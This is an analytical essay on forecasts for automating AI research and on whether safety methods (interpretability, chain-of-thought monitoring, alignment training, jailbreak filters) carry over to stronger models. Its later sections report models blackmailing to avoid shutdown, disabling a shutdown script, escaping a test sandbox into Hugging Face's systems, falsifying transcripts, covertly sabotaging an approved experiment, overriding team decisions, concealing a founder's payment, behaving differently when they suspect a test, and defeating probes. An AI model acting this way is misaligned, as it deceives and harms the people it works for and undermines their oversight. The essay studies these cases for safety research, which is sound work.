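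In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. This doubling time, about 110 days, is shorter than before. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

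The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that they changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some past growth look more impressive than it was, but the leading models passed that range long ago.

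A more serious problem is that nobody knows what task length would amount to automating research. In August the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite length would be enough. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That fits the models' poor results on open-ended research elsewhere.

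Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the METR trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI observes and 41 times those Google observes. Part of this gap is expected because METR's human times come from people new to a project, and an experienced employee would be faster. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a factor of 33 would correspond to a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean a longer delay.

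### Measurements inside Anthropic

Data on AI companies' own research is more direct evidence of when AI will automate that research. The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, considered what such a rise implies about the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double the engineer's output. An eightfold rise suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code is less valuable. One commenter reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones only about as often.

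Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development AI does, sorted by level of automation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extending the graph this way assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

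The most influential evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores, most of them from tasks with clear goals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

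METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 added to the earlier rate of 1, so the speedup from AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the public data points also fit a large one-off jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which would still mean that progress has sped up.

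In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed it.

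Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In April, staff put the speed-up at about four times, and Cotra cites informal reports of about twelve times now. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people answer such questions poorly. In an earlier trial, METR had found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

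METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a better method. METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used one task and compared only the two models, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

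### Turning measurements into dates

The AI Futures Project's August forecast shows how a simple model works. Its milestone was automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If AI now makes coders *u* times as fast, full automation corresponds to *U* times, and *u* − 1 doubles every *D* months, then

months left = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

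Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = 5, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. He treated 1.04, from METR's trial, as a rough lower bound for *u*. Using that value gives nearly 45 months, or spring 2030. So if the exponential growth continues, even a very large disagreement about today's speed-up changes the date by only two years.

By November the group was forecasting a harder milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, ask when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used several methods:

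| Method | Date for full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

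Most of these methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those sources are wrong, several of the dates are wrong too. All the authors still concluded that full automation would probably come in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little under 50%.

These dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Anyone who expects a long pause should add it to them.

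### Panels and staff surveys

Survey respondents can weigh considerations that no model covers, but the results depend on who answers and when. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. It asked them in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic asked its staff and the US public whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among staff who responded, 91% said yes, compared with 39% of the public, although the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

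| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| Ord | AI doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and could take over if misaligned | Median 2038 |
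| Superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | Median 2050, on the same condition |

An AI could make a great discovery while people still ran most of its developer's research, so the staff survey is weak evidence about full automation. AI that can do all white-collar work is very close to the panel's milestone, so the gap of about 20 years between those two forecasts is mostly real disagreement. The panel answered before METR published its assessment, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not two decades. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but they also chose to work at a company whose plans depend on rapid progress.

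### How earlier forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered that the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project also noted that, unlike in the scenario, China's government had not brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026. But if METR is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is now about five months ahead of the scenario.

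Many forecasts for 2026 were too cautious. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave it a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, about a working week. Within weeks a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Researchers had also expected models to manage 7-minute tasks by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by 2030 without writing down their reasoning, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

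The AI Futures Project was surprised too. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Early in the year, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In mid-2025 Greenblatt noted that progress had been slower than some good arguments had suggested, but a year later it turned out that he and many others had underestimated it. Planners should expect today's forecast dates to move by another year or more, and that change may come within months.

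### How fast progress could go afterwards

Once AI does the research, each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's capabilities first double six months after full automation. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits within 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. If each instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the tenth alone takes 31 months. The outcome depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

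Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that in real systems some limit eventually slows such growth and produces an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where the limit is for automated AI research. It could be far above human level.

Cotra's analysis of the doubling at Anthropic helps show how strong the limits are now. Models improve through better algorithms, which contribute growth *s*, and through more computing power for training, which contributes growth *c*. Doubling total growth without buying chips any faster requires algorithms to supply 2*s* + *c*, so they must improve 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast. Cotra estimates this multiple at 2.5 to 3.

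Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would then take about six times as much labour (2.5²). Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour must now be about tenfold. She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside.

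This is evidence for both sides. A speed-up of that size would be astonishing, and Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold gain in labour would only double progress, because bottlenecks limit the effect of the extra labour. On the same assumptions, with *c*/*s* = 0.5, quadrupling the original rate would require algorithms to improve 5.5 times as fast and labour to speed up about 30 times, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. Many fast copies of a capable AI researcher might supply that much labour.

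In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If algorithms have dominated, *c*/*s* is small and AI that improves algorithms is speeding up the largest source of progress, which strengthens the case for a fast takeoff. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This weakens the case, because it suggests that a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back even a huge AI workforce.

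### Other bottlenecks

New algorithms help only once a company has trained a model with them. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Halstead also worried about sequential steps missing from the forecasting model, and in a quarter of his simulated cases he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that can do nearly all expert work. Lifland suspected a shortage of good training data could delay automated coding. However, Halstead thought automating chip design and production would make a takeoff of more than five years unlikely.

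Human review can also be a bottleneck. After Claude began writing most of the code at Anthropic, checking it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI approve its own work, but it would lose one of its main safeguards.

Research judgment may be the most important of these. According to gentic.news, the best model in Anthropic's tests chose a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time in April, up from 51% the previous November. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing a project, and the failed evaluation designs suggest that AI is still weak at choosing projects.

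METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Lifland and colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027 and see a substantial chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of that year, so they think takeoff could last only months. A takeoff that short is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for their date for automated research, because nobody has yet observed research done without people.

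### What would change the forecasts

Another assessment like METR's, preferably at several companies, would be the most useful evidence. Short timelines become more likely if Anthropic's index keeps rising by 29 points a year or more. If the rise slows towards 15 points a year, much of the recent gain was probably a one-off jump. If full automation is close, the task lengths that OpenAI and Google record in their own work should start catching up with METR's trend. An AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use would be another sign of short timelines.

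Estimating takeoff speed requires separate evidence. Suppose the measured speed-up researchers get from AI rose from tenfold to thirtyfold while models still improved at only twice the old rate. That would suggest experiments or some other bottleneck limit progress, and takeoff would probably be slow even if AI replaced every researcher. If progress in capabilities sped up along with research labour, a fast takeoff would be more likely.

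Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI development continued without any slowdown and AI were still not close to automating research by the end of 2028. If companies paused before then, a missed date would be weaker evidence against his forecast.

### When a different forecast should change the plan

A planner doesn't have to settle these disputes before acting, because many different forecasts lead to the same decision. Suppose a team has to choose between the two projects from the first worked example, the two-year one worth 40 and the six-year one worth 100. Unfinished work again counts for nothing, and the probabilities are invented:

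| Forecast | AGI within 2 years | In years 2 to 6 | Later | Value of the quick project | Value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very soon | 60% | 30% | 10% | 16 | 10 |
| Fairly soon | 30% | 35% | 35% | 28 | 35 |
| Medium | 5% | 20% | 75% | 38 | 75 |
| Late | 1% | 4% | 95% | 39.6 | 95 |

The slow project is better under both the medium and late forecasts, even though their medians could be many years apart. The better project differs between the first two forecasts, which are only a few years apart. The team should switch to the quick project only if it thinks AGI has more than a 60% chance of arriving in the four years after the first two, given that it hasn't arrived by then. The chance of AGI within two years doesn't affect this choice, because neither project would be ready, but it does affect whether the team should drop both for one that takes six months.

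Forecasts have to differ even more to change decisions about cheap precautions. A measure that costs $2 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if AGI arrived early is worth taking whenever the chance of early arrival is above 2%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both take it. They should disagree about expensive and irreversible choices, such as closing a long research programme or spending a whole endowment by 2028. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

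## Does research on today's models carry over to stronger ones

A safety method has to work on the models that exist when people need it, however much time is left. The past two years are a partial test of whether methods carry over to stronger models. In 2025 researchers said what they expected from several methods, and models have since gone from mostly answering questions to working alone for days. That change made some methods stop working, even though it is small compared with the step to superintelligence.

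### The hope of a brain scan

Hopes were especially high for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected it within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that this might still be too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

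Much of his optimism came from a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Most single neurons in a language model seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and they think it lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle the jumble by rewriting the model's internal activity *a* as a sum:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

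Each *d* is a pattern of activity that ideally stands for one concept, and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present. Nearly all the *f*s are zero at any moment, so a person can look at the few that aren't. Anthropic found more than 30 million such patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. Researchers had also begun to trace how concepts lead to one another. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which led to "Austin".

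### What two teams gave up

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete understanding of models in 2025 and explained why that December in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal activity as the sum of a few patterns, and had measured progress by how closely that sum matched the real activity. The match improved, but nobody knew what a better match was good for. The team learned more from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. For example, it had expected probes built on these patterns to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for, but puts much less work into improving them.

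Its projects now usually have a "proxy task", something measurable on current models that stands in for a problem expected to matter with AGI. Researchers try the simplest methods first and aim to drop a direction if it shows no promise within two weeks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers planned to look inside the model only if simpler methods failed. They read its chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

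One commenter objected that the greatest discoveries don't come from this kind of planning, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their work would change the world, especially within ten years. The commenter also feared that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that not everyone thinks survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. The team agrees that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many.

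The team's change of direction is a bet that AGI will arrive early. If it does, the team thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so understanding current models is worthwhile. Someone who expects a very different design has less reason to join them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Part of the reason is that when a model breaks a rule, the company needs to know what it was "thinking" at the time, and the model's written reasoning may not show it.

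Two leading teams have now set the same goal aside, but neither has shown that it is impossible. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that networks mostly don't use superposition. According to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main job, while only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If this holds generally, whole networks may be far easier to understand than most researchers assumed. This is still a working hypothesis, and the blogger Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Goodfire has not begun full audits of trillion-parameter models.

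### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic has had more success with turning a model's activity into sentences. The method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* uses three copies of a model. One is the model they want to understand, which they leave unchanged. A second copy receives a piece of its internal activity, *a*, and writes a text about it. A third copy sees only that text and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

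*a* → text → *â*

Training rewards the last two copies for making *â* as similar to *a* as possible. Only the text passes between them, so omitting something important makes the reconstruction worse. In one example, the translation showed that a Claude model writing a couplet had already planned to end the rhyme with "rabbit".

This training doesn't directly reward a text for being true, or even readable, but the texts became more informative as training went on in all three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. The texts also contain mistakes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that mentioned a white jacket found nowhere in the transcript. Anyone can catch this error by checking the transcript, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other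 means.

Other ways of reading a model's activity are improving too. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a technique that identifies the concepts in a model's middle layers from how small changes there affect what comes later. Their October version handles different kinds of activity separately and discards those that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

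Anthropic tested whether translations help to find hidden aims on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had trained to have a secret motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an auditor had to work out what lay behind them. Without seeing the training data, auditors with translations succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability tools. Even with translations, then, auditors failed at least 85% of the time on an old and fairly weak model. On this evidence, Anthropic will probably miss its goal for 2027, although the 5 to 10 years that Amodei allowed for a full scan have barely begun.

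In May, Anthropic considered that translating a model's internal activity into text required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every piece of activity it reads. By December, according to Lindsey, translation tools formed the basis of monitors that the company runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

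The technique should be fairly easy to carry over to new models, since the translator starts as a copy of the model researchers want to study. But they have to train a new translator for each model, and nobody knows whether a copy of a scheming model would make a good one. Simpler tools, such as probes, can also be defeated. Henry, who builds probes, cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe caught nothing after an attack. The attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. As Shah and colleagues warn, a developer could cause the same failure by accident if it trained a model not to set off alarms.

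### Tests that models recognise

Interpretability has also helped repair a test that had stopped working. Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study put models in fictional situations where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A Claude model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the harmful action in none of 100 such scenarios. If its true rate had been 3%, the chance of seeing no harmful actions in 100 independent trials would have been only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the rate appeared to be below 3%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, the model's output mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

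Anthropic's researchers then weakened that suspicion. One way was to compare the model's activity on the phrases "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They took the difference between the two, *v*, and steered the model away from it. In its simplest form, steering means changing the model's activity as it works to

*a*′ = *a* − *c* × *v*

where *c* sets the strength of the change. With some choices of *v*, the model took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though in most settings the rate stayed between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had no such effect, so the change wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the case to argue for simple tools over ambitious reverse-engineering.

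People disagree about what the result means. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* concludes that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, according to Henry, and points out that even the steered model was no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. Anthropic's reading is less alarming, but on either reading, the score of zero was little evidence of what the model would do when it didn't suspect a test.

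Models can also suspect a test without saying so. One test checked whether Claude would do damage while coding, for example by deleting important files. Claude never mentioned being tested, but translations of its internal activity showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. Testers who rely on what a model writes will therefore miss many results they should discount.

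### Reading the chain of thought

Hobbhahn's minimum plan depends heavily on monitoring the chain of thought. An incident in July 2026 suggests that this still works on some very capable models. AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, OpenAI concluded that the monitor it uses on deployed models, which wasn't running, would have noticed the early signs and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgment, made in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents wrote down enough for a monitor to catch them.

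METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. The agents believed that a scorer would read the transcripts, and extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. A company can prevent some of this by keeping its records where agents can't change them, but it is harder to deal with a model that never writes down its plans.

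Two findings suggest that this is becoming more likely. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a reader can learn less from it about what the model is doing. The first finding alone would be less worrying, because a model could be good at silent reasoning and still write down everything important.

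The loss is likely to be gradual. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad actions when the model has written down its plan, and 30% when it has only the actions to go on. If *w* is the share of bad actions with a written plan, the monitor catches

0.9 × *w* + 0.3 × (1 − *w*)

of the total. With *w* at 90%, that is 84%. With *w* at 50%, it is 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second monitor that reads internal activity becomes more valuable as the text gets less informative. If it caught 40% of what the first monitor missed, the total would go from 60% back up to 76%. Nanda makes the same argument in a passage that Henry quotes: a signal that misses many things is still worth having if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other safeguards.

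For now, models still write out some reasoning that incriminates them. In a simulation from the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to an experiment that its simulated colleagues had approved. After reading their messages, it reasoned that openly cancelling the job would alert them and that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". It then swapped a file so that the experiment would appear to run normally but have no effect. Someone reading this reasoning as it was written could have stopped the model. However, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who ran the simulation for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, caution that such reasoning may not reflect a model's real reasons.

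### Teaching a model why

Alignment training had to change when models became agents. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations with a user. This training worked well enough for chatbots, but models trained this way sometimes resorted to blackmail when they had tools and a goal to pursue. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this and which fixes carried over to new situations.

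Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and then tested it in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. In a third set of examples, quite different from the tests, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Sizes are in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads.

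| Extra training | Size | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | | 19% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of similar temptations, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Most of its effect came from the last step in producing it, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

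Training on advice also carried over better. The model trained this way did best overall in a separate automated audit, while training on near-copies of the tests improved test scores but not audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had used it on Sonnet 4.5, which rarely blackmailed anyone afterwards but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

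Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned from human writing when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. It may treat a test as the opening of a dramatic story, and many stories about AI end badly. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The researchers therefore had models write documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

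Anthropic has used these techniques on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. But most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence of how the techniques work as models get stronger. Chen and colleagues provide a little evidence, since the fixes in their trial also worked on somewhat larger models, but those models were all small by current standards.

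Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious training generalises badly and that teaching reasons generalises better, but they measured the improvement with simulations that cover only some of the ways a model can go wrong. Lindsey warns that alignment training still often fails to carry over, even at a company that knows about the better methods.

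### New failures after the old ones

If the training had taught models to behave well in general, they should also behave well in situations they weren't trained for. Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They ran one of these, the simulation with Gemini, 20 times on each of 12 models.

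Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. None of the other ten models interfered secretly, but most of them quite often blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 did this in 8, 13, 2 and 5 of 20 runs, respectively. Their openness is a real success, but they still overrode people's decisions, and Opus 4.8 did so more often than 4.7.

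In another simulation, a company founder used GPT-5.5 to hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. The model sent the misleading notices and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, then refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In a similar run it refused to send the notices, and in a third it sent them but later warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. The model evidently recognises the problem some of the time but does not respond to it consistently.

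Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the first scenario mainly to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so their results can't be used to rank the models. The samples are also very small. A model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. Suspecting a test also doesn't always stop a model from misbehaving. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

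Failures have also occurred outside simulations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In a fourth case, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed an operational security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

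It had already described both problems in its published reports on earlier models. So its tests had identified how later models would go wrong, but its training had not removed the problems. This is more encouraging for research on evaluation than for research on training.

Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a wider review, dated October 9, of unintended actions Claude took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the websites belong to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

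OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The case shows that alignment tests can still find faults in a frontier model, that a company will sometimes act on them even to its own disadvantage, and that a newer model isn't automatically better behaved.

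### A safeguard that arrived early

Anthropic's work on its filters against weapons-related requests has gone better than planned. Anthropic runs a programme that pays people who find serious jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking the filters. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would manage this by January 1, 2027.

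The company met the goal on October 6, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It built an automated system to attack the filters and compared the system's findings with those from the reward programmes it ran for its biological weapons filters between April and September.

Testing filters for jailbreaks carries over to new models unusually well. People can usually check whether a jailbreak gets dangerous information past the filter. The filters are separate from the main model, so much of the same testing can continue when that model changes. And if attackers get better AI, the system that looks for weaknesses before they do gets it too.

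The success is narrow, because finding a hole in a filter is only the first step towards closing it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

### What expired and what lasted

Most of this research didn't simply succeed or fail when models changed:

| Research | State in December 2026 | Main reason |
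|---|---|---|
| Safety training based only on chats | Expired | Models became agents |
| Training on near-copies of a test | Expired | It improved the test score more than the model |
| The original blackmail tests | Largely expired as a measure of new models | Developers have mostly fixed the behaviour, and models often recognise tests |
| Complete reverse-engineering | Two leading teams have set it aside | It is too slow if AGI comes early |
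| Sparse autoencoders | Adapted for exploring models | Simpler tools do as well when researchers know what they are looking for |
| Alignment training in general | Adapted to teach reasons as well as behaviour | Reasons carry over further than examples |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Still useful, but weakening | Models can do more without writing |
| Simple probes and steering | Lasted | Researchers can cheaply repeat them on each new model |
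| Attacking filters to find their weaknesses | Lasted and improved | People can check the results |

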